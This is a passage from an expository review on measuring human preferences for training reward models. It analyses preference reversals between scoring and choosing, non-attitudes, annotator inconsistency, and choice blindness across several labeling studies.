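It is hard to predict from this account where in the range an answer will fall. If people answer at random, the theory makes definite predictions. If choosing and scoring push them toward different parts of the range, imprecision only makes a reversal possible, and the procedure still determines its direction. The strong preferences that students reported in the 1971 experiment are also evidence against imprecision.

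In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi offered another reason why a preference may not settle a choice: people can have more than one value without having resolved how to trade them off. Someone may know exactly how much caution and candor each medical answer contains, and care about both, without having decided which to prioritize.

Levi represented this state of mind as a set of permissible rankings. An option is admissible if at least one of those rankings puts it first. If several options are admissible, the person may use a secondary consideration to pick one, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome, but picking it does not show that she prefers it. On this account, a reversal can occur because different questions lead her to use different secondary considerations while the conflict stays unresolved.

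Suppose the annotator scores the cautious answer 9 for caution and 4 for candor, and the frank answer 4 for caution and 9 for candor. The cautious answer ranks first if she gives caution more than half the weight, and the frank answer ranks first if she gives candor more than half. If she has not settled the weights, both are admissible. A third answer that scores 5 on both is not admissible, because at least one of the other two scores 6.5 or more under any weighting. Her labels can therefore reliably show that the third answer is not the best, even though they do not rank the other two.

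A reward model has to give each answer one score, so training on a labeler's choice turns any unresolved conflict behind it into a ranking, which Levi considers the artifact. His account explains why a thoughtful person might favor different answers in different formats, but it doesn't predict which answer each format will produce without a further assumption about the secondary considerations.

### A preference formed while answering

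Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the view that people construct preferences on the spot rather than consult a master list, at least when choices are important, complex or unfamiliar. They may start from a number and adjust it, rely on the most important attribute, ignore what the options share, or think of extra considerations until one option looks clearly better. Different questions encourage different methods, so they can lead the same person to different preferences.

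In one experiment Slovic describes, people compared an improvement in air quality with a better computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference. People look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. When they set a price, they think of what computers cost. It is hard to say which response is distorted, because few people have had to weigh clean air against a computer.

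In *Value Elicitation* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a spectrum. At one end, people have a ready answer to any question about their values. At the other, they have stable values only for simple and familiar matters and must work out the rest when someone asks. A preference for tea over coffee belongs near the first end, while a view on how frank an AI model should be about someone else's scan is probably nearer the second.

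People usually offer more money for better things and demand more for longer ordeals, as they would if they had stable values. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed that this order can form around an arbitrary starting point. The researchers asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Some of the purchases were real. Students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth would pay an average of $16 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the highest fifth would pay $56. Even so, more than 95% of the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

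In the other experiments, participants sampled an unpleasant experience first, so they knew what they were pricing. In one, 132 people heard a 30-second screech. One group then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and a third saw no figure. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for screeches of different lengths. People who had seen the 10-cent figure asked for 40 cents on average, those who had seen the 50-cent figure asked for 60, and those who had seen none asked for 44. All three groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the gap between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups did not close over nine trials.

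Auctions didn't close the gap either. Bidders in each auction converged on a price, but that price depended on their group's arbitrary starting point. To listen to a minute of noise, groups that started from 10 cents asked for an average of 67 cents, while groups that started from a dollar asked for $2.11. Bidders who saw only their own group's prices could easily have mistaken this agreement for evidence of what the noise was really worth.

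The first number also mattered more than later ones. In another experiment, people considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for listening to three different noises, in rising or falling order. For the third noise, those who had started at 10 cents and had just seen 90 asked for 45 cents. Those who had started at 90 and had just seen 10 asked for 63.

An arbitrary starting level does no harm to a reward model if the order of preferences is stable, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the preferences a Bradley-Terry model predicts. The starting number also had no measurable effect on how people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus. But the last experiment shows that a starting point can change choices too. People chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to various lengths of noise. Those who had first considered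 one minute of noise would listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would listen for up to 162 seconds. If the choice were between the drink and two minutes of noise, the average person in the first group would drink and the average person in the second would listen.

The size of these effects is less certain than the original figures suggest. In 2014 the economists Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List reported that a repeat of the first noise experiment found a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Whatever the size of the effects, an annotator's consistency within one procedure does not show that she had the preference beforehand, because she may be remembering and following her earlier answers. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports that people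 sometimes have no pre-existing sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

If the annotator constructs her preference when asked, there is no earlier value of u to recover by subtracting d_f. She may prefer the cautious answer when she sees the two side by side, because comparing them makes her think about what could go wrong, but prefer the frank one when she sees them one at a time and thinks about how much each would help. In that case, "artifact" has to mean a flaw in how she formed the preference. A score influenced by an irrelevant number would show such a flaw, but a choice that took account of a risk she noticed only by comparing the answers might not.

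Defining artifacts this way requires a standard for good construction. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade compared such a standard to a building code in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999). Slovic describes a similar problem that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about medicine. A doctor who explains the options helps form the patient's preference, so promising to respect what the patient already wants is not enough. MacLean thought doctors should accept this role consciously and avoid dominating the patient, but he gave no simple rules for doing so. The lack of agreed rules is a weak point of the constructive view, because two careful procedures can produce opposite preferences.

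### No preference at all

Some answers may not express even a temporary preference. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Survey results can change sharply when "I don't know" is an option.

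Unstable answers alone do not prove that a preference is missing. Converse compared answers given two years apart with answers given four years apart. If people were slowly changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. On some questions they matched about equally well, as they would if some people held a fixed view and the rest answered at random. But in 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen argued that vague questions could explain the same pattern. If everyone holds a stable view and each interview adds a new random error, answers will match equally well however far apart the interviews are.

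Non-attitudes can produce lopsided reversals if people without a view follow a cue, but not if they answer at random. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators have a view about the medical answers, and 36 of them prefer the frank one. The other 40 have no view, but 30 of them click on the cautious answer because it looks safer. The cautious answer wins 54 to 46, although most annotators with a view prefer the frank one. The labels from the 40 without a view are entirely artifacts, and no better measurement could replace them because those annotators have no preference to measure.

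Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such people from someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts. That person may have a weak preference that depends on which considerations come to mind, and a developer could reasonably train on it. Someone with a non-attitude has no preference for the variation to reveal. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because someone who follows a cue may sincerely believe, while answering, that it is a good reason.

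### What happens when people see that their answers conflict

Showing people both of their answers is one way to tell the readings apart. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman argued that people can sometimes say which answer better represents their "true self". His example was a theatergoer who has lost either a ticket or its price in cash and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, then changed their minds when they considered the lost cash. People who considered the lost cash first were willing to buy a ticket, and remained willing when they considered the lost ticket. Kahneman took this as a sign that people trust the broader view of their finances more.

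Kahneman had seen a different reaction to a disease problem that describes the same programs in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. People who learned that their two answers conflicted were "dumbfounded" and thought that neither description revealed what they really preferred. He concluded that for some questions the true self has no answer. Both observations were informal, so they show that these reactions can occur but not how often.

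The annotator might look at her two responses and say that she scored the cautious answer too low because she hadn't noticed how much the frank one assumed about the scan. That would be some reason to think the scores were mistaken. She might instead say that either answer is fine, that she is torn, or that she doesn't care. Sugden doubts that such judgments are stable, since a person's view of which answer reflects her true self may depend on the context in which someone asks. If the annotator prefers the cautious answer when a colleague shows her the conflict and the frank one when a patient does, then showing her the conflict is only another labeling procedure.

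## Do annotators rank AI answers differently under different labeling formats?

The experiments with gambles and household goods do not show whether the same thing happens when people judge AI answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran an early direct test in *Peering Through Preferences*, collecting both scores and choices for the same 500 pairs of answers. They reported that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of the pairs. This figure overstates the effect of format, because most of the disagreements involve ties and some of the rest would have occurred without any change of format.

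### 500 pairs, scored and compared

Bansal and colleagues hired 26 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The answers averaged about 50 words. Thirteen annotators scored one answer at a time from 1 to 7. The other 13 saw two answers together and picked the better one, or clicked a button labeled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Both groups had instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgment.

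Four people judged each item, and Bansal and colleagues combined the labels of three of them. They used the majority choice when annotators picked between answers. When annotators gave scores, they averaged each answer's scores, rounded to a whole number, and counted the answer with the higher rounded average as the winner. The table gives the share of the 500 pairs that fell into each combination.

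| | Choice: tie | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Scores: answer 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Scores: answer 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 100% |

The formats agree in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues count all other pairs as inconsistent and do not break them down further. In 45.0% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while in only 14.2% the two formats gave opposite winners. About three quarters of the reported disagreement therefore comes from pairs that were tied under only one format.

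Ties are weak evidence of a changed preference here, because they were easier to produce by scoring answers than by comparing them directly. Annotators comparing answers were asked to use the tie button sparingly, while nothing discouraged those scoring from giving many answers the same number. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, so most scores were 5, 6 or 7 and many pairs were bound to tie. Rounding the average scores also made some ties arbitrary. Averages of 4.33 and 4.67 round to 4 and 5, which counts as a win, while averages of 4.67 and 5.33 are twice as far apart but both round to 5, which counts as a tie.

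The strict reversals are more serious. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in 34% of those (14.2 divided by 41.5). Choosing winners at random would have given 50%. Because both formats produced a winner in only about 200 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 41%.

Chance also puts the overall agreement in perspective. If scores and choices had nothing to do with each other, but each format kept its own share of ties and wins, they would still agree on about 33% of pairs:

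0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.33

The actual 40.6% is only a little higher. So the ties make the 60% figure a misleading measure of reversals, but the two formats still don't agree closely when ties are removed. A developer who trained on the choices and dropped the ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would keep 69% of the pairs. The scores would match about two fifths of those labels, contradict one fifth, and be tied for the rest.

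### How much would people disagree without a change of format?

None of these figures isolates the effect of the format, because annotators also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of the other three and found 62.7% agreement. They counted half an agreement when only one side called a tie, so this figure isn't comparable to the 40.6%. Applying the same rule to the table gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. By this measure, choices agreed with scores about as much as one annotator's choices agreed with the majority choice of the others.

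The format may have affected the rankings even though the two agreement rates are nearly equal. The 62.7% is the agreement between one annotator and a panel of three, while the 63.1% is between two panels of three, and panels are less noisy than individuals. If there are no ties and each annotator favors the better answer 70% of the time, one annotator will agree with a panel of three on 61% of pairs, but two such panels will agree on 66%. So if the format had no effect, Bansal and colleagues should have found agreement between the panels a few points above 62.7%. The shortfall may be a format effect, but it may also come from the different ways of combining scores and choices, or from different people giving them.

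Different people gave the scores and the choices, so the reversals are between groups, as in Hsee's study of dictionaries, not within one person. To test whether the result depended on the choice of annotators, Bansal and colleagues repeated the analysis with different sets of three of the four. The inconsistency varied with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. But any two sets share at least two annotators, so this check understates how much the result would change with new ones.

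The answers were also closer in quality in pairs where the two formats gave opposite winners. Their scores differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 points in pairs where scores and choices gave the same winner. A typical annotator's score was 1.08 points away from the average of three others, so many of these gaps were hardly larger than the ordinary difference between annotators.

A reversal between formats can depend on a single annotator's judgment. In one published example, Alpaca was asked to write a question about how often something happens, based on a sentence about a battle in Sarawak, and both its attempts were adequate. Two of three people preferred the first. Three others scored it 6, 7 and 5, and three scored the second 7, 6 and 7. The averages are 6 and 6.67, which rounds to 7, so the formats count as disagreeing. If one of the two people who preferred the first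 had chosen the second, the formats would have agreed. If one scorer had given the second a point less, its average would have rounded to 6 and the scores would have tied.

Other findings also suggest that judgments will often disagree even when the format stays the same. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that when an experimenter secretly swapped people's choice between two texts, they failed to notice 91% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified people judge hard pairs inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such inconsistency leaned in a consistent direction in two datasets of human feedback, so not all of it is harmless noise. Any test of a format effect first has to measure how inconsistent judgments are when the format doesn't change.

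### Scoring the two answers side by side

As with pricing and choosing bets, scoring and choosing in the main experiment differed both in the kind of response and in how many options people saw at once. To separate these two differences, Bansal and colleagues collected a third kind of label, for which annotators saw both answers together, as in a choice, but gave each one a score from 1 to 7. On 58% of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different result (a win for one answer or a tie) than the scores annotators gave when they saw each answer separately.

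Scores given to answers side by side agreed with scores given separately hardly any better than choices did. If people had disagreed in the main experiment because numbers and choices call for different kinds of thinking, the two sets of scores should have agreed much better. Bansal and colleagues infer that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together, as Hsee's evaluability hypothesis would predict. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that near-ties are so common that any two sets of scores from these annotators would disagree on more than half the pairs. Distinguishing the two explanations would require collecting the separate scores twice. It would also help to know how often the side-by-side scores matched the choices, which Bansal and colleagues do not report. If seeing the answers together is what matters, those two should agree clearly more often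 than either agrees with the separate scores.

### A design that would isolate the format

A crossed design, in which the same annotators judge the same pairs twice in each format, would supply the missing comparisons. An experimenter could then compare each person's first and second choices, their first and second scores, and their choices with their scores.

Leave ties aside, and suppose that for some pair an annotator favors answer A with probability p when choosing and with probability q when scoring. If each judgment is independent of the earlier ones, the chances of agreement are

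two choices: p² + (1 − p)²

two scorings: q² + (1 − q)²

one of each: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The average agreement rate within formats minus the rate across formats equals (p − q)², where p and q are the annotator's chances of favoring A under the two formats. If p and q are both 0.7, all three agreement rates are 58%, so the annotator's choices and scores conflict 42% of the time even though the format has no effect. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.4, the annotator agrees with herself 55% of the time on average within a format but only 46% of the time across formats, a difference of 9 points, or 0.3². Averaged over all the pairs, this difference is zero only if the format never changes anyone's chance of favoring A.

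The independence assumption fails if annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, which would raise agreement within a format and make the format effect look larger than it is. The repeats should therefore be far apart, with other items in between. Half of the annotators should start with scores and half with choices, so that practice and fatigue affect both formats equally. Annotators should also be equally able to declare a tie in both formats. Adding side-by-side scores as a third format would show whether any effect comes from seeing both answers or from giving scores rather than choices.

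Even a well-run crossed experiment can miss a real effect if researchers compare only agreement rates. A format that shifts every annotator's probability of favoring an answer by 10 points changes agreement by only 1 point, since 0.1 squared is 0.01. This is smaller than the random variation in an agreement rate, which is about 2 points with 500 pairs. Finding a difference between formats would not prove that preferences reversed, because noisier scoring also changes these probabilities. For example, an annotator who favors A 90% of the time when choosing and 70% when scoring prefers A in both formats.

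The gamble experiments avoided both problems because researchers could tell the safer bet from the long shot and count the reversals in each direction. In the table from Bansal and colleagues, "answer 1" and "answer 2" are arbitrary labels, so the similar rates of the two kinds of reversal (7.8% and 6.4%) don't show what sort of answer gained from the change in format. Researchers could test this by identifying the more cautious and the franker answer in each of the same pairs. If annotators chose the cautious answer 60% of the time but scored it higher only 50% of the time, the 10-point difference would be about three times the random variation expected with 500 pairs. This test is far more sensitive than counting disagreements, and it measures the part of the effect that would remain after averaging.

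### Newer comparisons of scores and choices

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a 2024 NVIDIA dataset, the same annotators gave both scores and choices, and the two agree closely. They rated two answers to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which answer was better and by how much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. Where the two helpfulness scores were equal, 45.5% of pairs still received a consistent preference for one answer. This suggests that many ties in the scores reflect a coarse scale, since people could see differences too small to be worth a whole point.

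The high correlation does not rule out a format effect. The annotators saw both answers while scoring, so the dataset doesn't compare separate with joint evaluation. They also chose just after scoring, when it would have been awkward to prefer the answer they had rated less helpful. NVIDIA had also filtered out outlying judgments. The result is still good evidence that switching from scores to a choice need not by itself change the ranking, at least when the same person does both in one sitting.

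In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three formats, changing one thing at a time. In the first, the translators saw one translation and marked its errors, which a formula turned into a score. In the second, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better or that they were "about the same". The table shows how often two formats gave the same result, whether a winner or a tie.

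| Formats compared | What changes | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate marking and side-by-side marking | Seeing one or both | 62% | 65% |
| Side-by-side marking and choice | Kind of response | 63% | 63% |
| Separate marking and choice | Both | 57% | 54% |

Changing either the number of translations on the screen or the kind of response is associated with about the same amount of disagreement, and changing both is associated with more. This is what one would expect if both mattered. The evidence is only suggestive, because the translators did not repeat any format, so nobody knows how much their answers would have differed without a change of format. The separate markings also date from 2023 and the other two sets from 2024, with a year of other work in between.

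Song and colleagues did find that separate evaluation can produce false differences. Two translations of a sentence often contain the same mistake. When translators marked Chinese-to-English texts separately, they marked these shared errors consistently only 27% of the time, compared with 67% when they saw the texts together. A translator who catches an error in one text but overlooks it in the other makes the two look different in quality when they are not. This also helps explain why separate marking led to the fewest ties, about 7% of pairs in each language, compared with 16% to 19% for choices. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite, more ties in scores than in choices, so neither format consistently produces more ties. The number of ties depends on how finely the scale divides the answers and how the choice screen treats a tie.

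The differences between formats mostly disappeared when Song and colleagues averaged over many sentences. They compared ten pairs of translation systems, chosen to be close in quality, and all three formats gave the same order within nine of the pairs. In the tenth, the choices favored a different system than the other two formats did, but not by a statistically significant margin. This agreement is evidence against a strong bias toward particular systems. But a reward model learns from individual texts, and a format could favor some kinds of sentences over others without changing a system's average.

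The study closest to a crossed design, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), is about paintings. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three genres, scored 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, the same specialists compared 612 pairs of paintings per genre on the same five qualities, and could declare a tie.

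The specialists agreed with one another more when choosing between paintings than when scoring them. Zhao and colleagues converted each person's scores into wins and ties on the same 612 pairs, so that both formats had the same three possible outcomes. All five specialists agreed on 42.4% of the choices but only 28.7% of the converted scores. The conversion compares each person's scores only with their own, so differences in strictness don't explain the gap. The five-point scale could explain part of it. Two specialists may both think one painting is slightly better, but one gives them a 4 and a 3 while the other gives both a 4.

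Greater agreement does not show that choices are closer to what the specialists value, since a format can bias everyone in the same direction. It also does not show how often specialists' choices contradict their own scores. Bansal's scorers and choosers were separate groups, although Zhao and colleagues cite the result as a case of the same annotators disagreeing with themselves.

Zhao and colleagues could answer that question better with their own data. Each specialist compared 30 pairs a second time and, depending on the person, gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. Each also scored ten paintings twice, which is enough to order 45 pairs twice. Together with the main data, these repeats provide all three comparisons that a crossed design needs. The main flaw is that scoring always came first, so the specialists already knew the paintings before comparing them. Zhao and colleagues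 plan to release the individual judgments, and anyone could then check whether a specialist's choices match their scores less often than expected from the repeats. The result would still be about experts looking at art, who may hold firmer views than people reading an unfamiliar AI answer.

### Which qualities count for more?

If annotators rank answers in a systematically different order under two formats, they must give some quality more weight under one format than under the other. Bansal and colleagues say in their abstract that people gave higher scores to denser answers but favored accuracy when choosing between answers. This would fit the prominence effect, in which the most important attribute counts for more in a choice, but the example they discuss most fully suggests the opposite.

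In that example, Alpaca had to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about "peeling", naming two people only once each. Neither attempt had a blank. The first asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges. The second was a long story about two people that ended by giving the answer. Two of the three people who compared the attempts preferred the second, denser one, and one of those two called the first "kind of boring". The people who scored the attempts separately were stricter about the instructions. They gave the first an average of 4 and the second an average of 2, and listed the rules that the second had broken.

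This may be because someone scoring a single answer can compare it only with the instructions. When choosing between two answers that both fail, an annotator can ignore the failure they share, a habit Slovic describes, and look for another difference, such as which answer is more interesting. This explanation is plausible, but it accounts for only one example, in which a single vote decided the choice.

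The broader data support neither version if density means length. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Answers with an average score of 2 had 45 words and those with a score of 7 had 48, with no steady rise in between. All the answers were short and came from the same model, so length could matter more for the long answers of current systems.

The translation study gives better evidence that comparing answers side by side can add weight to a quality. Working from Chinese to English, translators marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two versions side by side. They had previously classed some of these as terminology or style errors. In a sample of 50 passages, Song and colleagues also found many that the translators had not marked at all when they saw each version separately. A fluent mistranslation is easy to miss alone, but a second version that disagrees with it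 gives the reader a reason to check. If that explains the result, accuracy resembles the number of entries in Hsee's dictionaries, which people could judge only by comparison. The extra weight would come from better information, and a developer would probably want to keep it. From English to German, the mix of errors was about the same in both formats, so the effect also depends on the material.

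Labeling instructions sometimes specify how annotators should weigh different qualities. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators choosing between two answers were to put following the prompt first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter answer if the two were otherwise tied. Annotators who score answers don't need such a rule, because they can give two answers the same score. A preference for the shorter of two otherwise equal answers in these choices may therefore come from the guidelines rather than the annotators.

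## How stable are annotators' judgments when the format stays the same?

Suppose the annotator who judged the two answers about the lung scan chooses the cautious one on Monday but scores the frank one higher on Thursday. The change in format may have changed her response, or she might have answered differently on Thursday anyway. Few human-feedback datasets contain planned repeats, which would help distinguish these explanations, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for accidental repeats. They presented the results in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The first version of their paper was titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*.

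### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses by how much they reveal about what the annotator values.

| Type | What lies behind the response | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
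| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task or the scale, or careless reading | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps a loosely formed one | Train on it |

Their "measurement artifact" differs from a procedural artifact. Careless reading mostly produces random error. An annotator who has no view but always clicks the safer-looking answer produces a procedural artifact, although that response would count as a non-attitude in the table.

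They place a response in the table by checking its consistency. Someone with a genuine preference should give about the same answer at another time, to another wording, in another order, and on other items that involve the same value. They tested the first two.

### Repeated items in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings for which the same person had given scores. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

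The PRISM search matched prompts but not answers, so its figure doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, and only 44 of those 65 had answers from the same model. In the 71 pairs with different answers, an annotator who preferred one answer to the other would be expected to score them differently.

It is unclear how many similar pairs PRISM contains. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The larger count probably includes different answers that a participant saw on the same screen. PRISM participants scored up to four answers to each opening prompt, so its 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 such pairs from the opening turns alone. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that the typical PRISM annotator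 was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs. That fits the larger set much better than the smaller one, and the inconsistency may mostly reflect people liking some answers more than others.

The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One annotator saw the greeting "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the answer 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases as follows:

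| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but loosely formed preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

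The 57% figure is the share of non-attitudes among the 44 cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores conflicted. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common each type is among all responses. Their coding also decided part of the result in advance. To classify a case, they asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They thought nobody could about greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. Contested values worry them most, but only four cases involved them, probably because short pleasantries are the exchanges most likely to recur word for word.

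Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two answers from the same model at each turn. Several published examples come from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", scored 100 and 50. If the model gave the same reply twice in one turn, that would produce this kind of match, and the participant would have scored both copies within moments of each other. In four of the published examples one score is 50, so people may sometimes have left a slider in the middle.

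The spread in the greeting's scores has another possible explanation. On opening turns, participants saw each answer next to up to three others, which could change from one conversation to the next. Someone with stable preferences might therefore give a plain "Hi there!" 100 next to a rambling reply and 10 next to a warmer one.

### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was clearly more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail.

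The 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings come from all seven comparisons, including the four where a careful rater should see a difference. In about 106 of these pairs, the annotator rated one prompt more than 15 points higher than the other, and the study also classified that prompt as worse. More than two fifths of the "inconsistent" ratings were therefore correct by the study's own standard.

In the equivalent pairs, which are a fairer test, 47 of 281 pairs of ratings (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points.

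| Equivalent pair | More than 30 points apart | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives, or of its chief executive | 5.0% | 0.0 |
| Reverse-engineering an app, as a security researcher or while studying the field | 22.2% | +1.1 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems, in two phrasings | 24.2% | −14.9 |

More than a fifth of annotators changed their rating a lot on the second pair. The increases and decreases were about equal, as random error would produce, so the average hardly moved. Only the ratings of the reactor prompts shifted in one direction, and one annotator rated those prompts 100 and 0.

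A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably disagree that the two reactor prompts are. The first is a question about how to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", which sounds reckless. The second is a request for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown, and someone who knows little about reactors might take it for an engineering problem.

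Even if the prompts are equivalent, rewording them tests description invariance, not procedure invariance, because it changes the text that people judge while the annotators use the same scale for both versions. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, Ghafouri and colleagues also varied the procedure by asking how much people "like" an answer or how much they "prefer" it, but the effects they report are for two pairs of harm prompts.

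In response to the objection that annotators were inattentive, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistencies remained among those who had passed attention checks. The checks rule out annotators who paid no attention at all, but not lapses on single items.

### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two AI answers, one of which drew on personal details about them, to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The other 32% includes cases where they now found the answers about the same, so fewer than 32% were complete reversals.

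An agreement rate of 68% is compatible with a fairly strong preference. Ignoring ties, an annotator who picks one answer four times out of five will give the same response on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeats. That preference corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

The same 68% could also come from people who have a fixed view on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Converse and Achen disagreed about this problem in political surveys. Two sessions can't distinguish the explanations, but ten could. People who pick their preferred answer 80% of the time would make the same choice in all ten sessions for only 11% of pairs, compared with 36% for people with fixed views on only some pairs.

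The sample is also too small to be a general baseline. With 75 comparisons, the true rate at which people repeat their choices could be from about 57% to 78%, and the range is probably wider because only ten people made the comparisons. Still, if people change about a third of their choices within one format, a similar amount of disagreement between their scores and choices doesn't need a special explanation.

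### People who didn't notice that their choice had changed

Wu studied what people know about a choice they have just made. The method comes from a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who secretly swapped photographs of faces after participants had chosen between them. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

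Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After ten of the choices, a new page asked the participant to explain the choice. Six of these pages showed the answer the participant had picked, but four showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not report anything wrong in 182 of the 200 trials with a swapped answer (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps.

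One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. On the next page, they saw the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

To find out where such reasons came from, Wu had AI raters compare each explanation with both answers, then checked the results by hand.

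| What the participant wrote | Trials |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fit the rejected answer on the screen | 42 |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had originally chosen | 69 |
| Wrote something too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 |

The 42 explanations that fit the rejected answer show that people can sincerely justify a choice they never made. They seem to infer a plausible reason from the text in front of them instead of remembering what influenced their choice. An annotator's written reasons are therefore weak evidence of what caused the choice. For example, even if annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference rarely mentioned style, it may have influenced them without their knowing.

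This does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. Wu's raters traced 69 explanations to the original answer and 42 to the substitute, although the original was no longer on the screen. The participants whose explanations fit the original apparently remembered something they had liked about it. Noticing the exchange also required participants to recognize a text from memory without seeing the alternative. A reader can reliably pick the clearer of two summaries and still not recognize it on the next page.

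Some participants may also have noticed and said nothing. Wu counted an exchange as detected only if the participant mentioned it, and nine people who had never objected described the trick in the final questionnaire. They may have thought they had clicked the wrong button, or not wanted to complain on a website that was paying them. Wu argues that an unreported exchange corrupts the data whether or not the participant noticed it, since annotation platforms record only the label. But in ordinary labeling nobody exchanges the answers, so the recorded label is the one the annotator gave.

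Finding out whether the choices were arbitrary would require a retest, which Wu leaves to future work. Many of the pairs were probably close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what would happen if one answer were clearly better.

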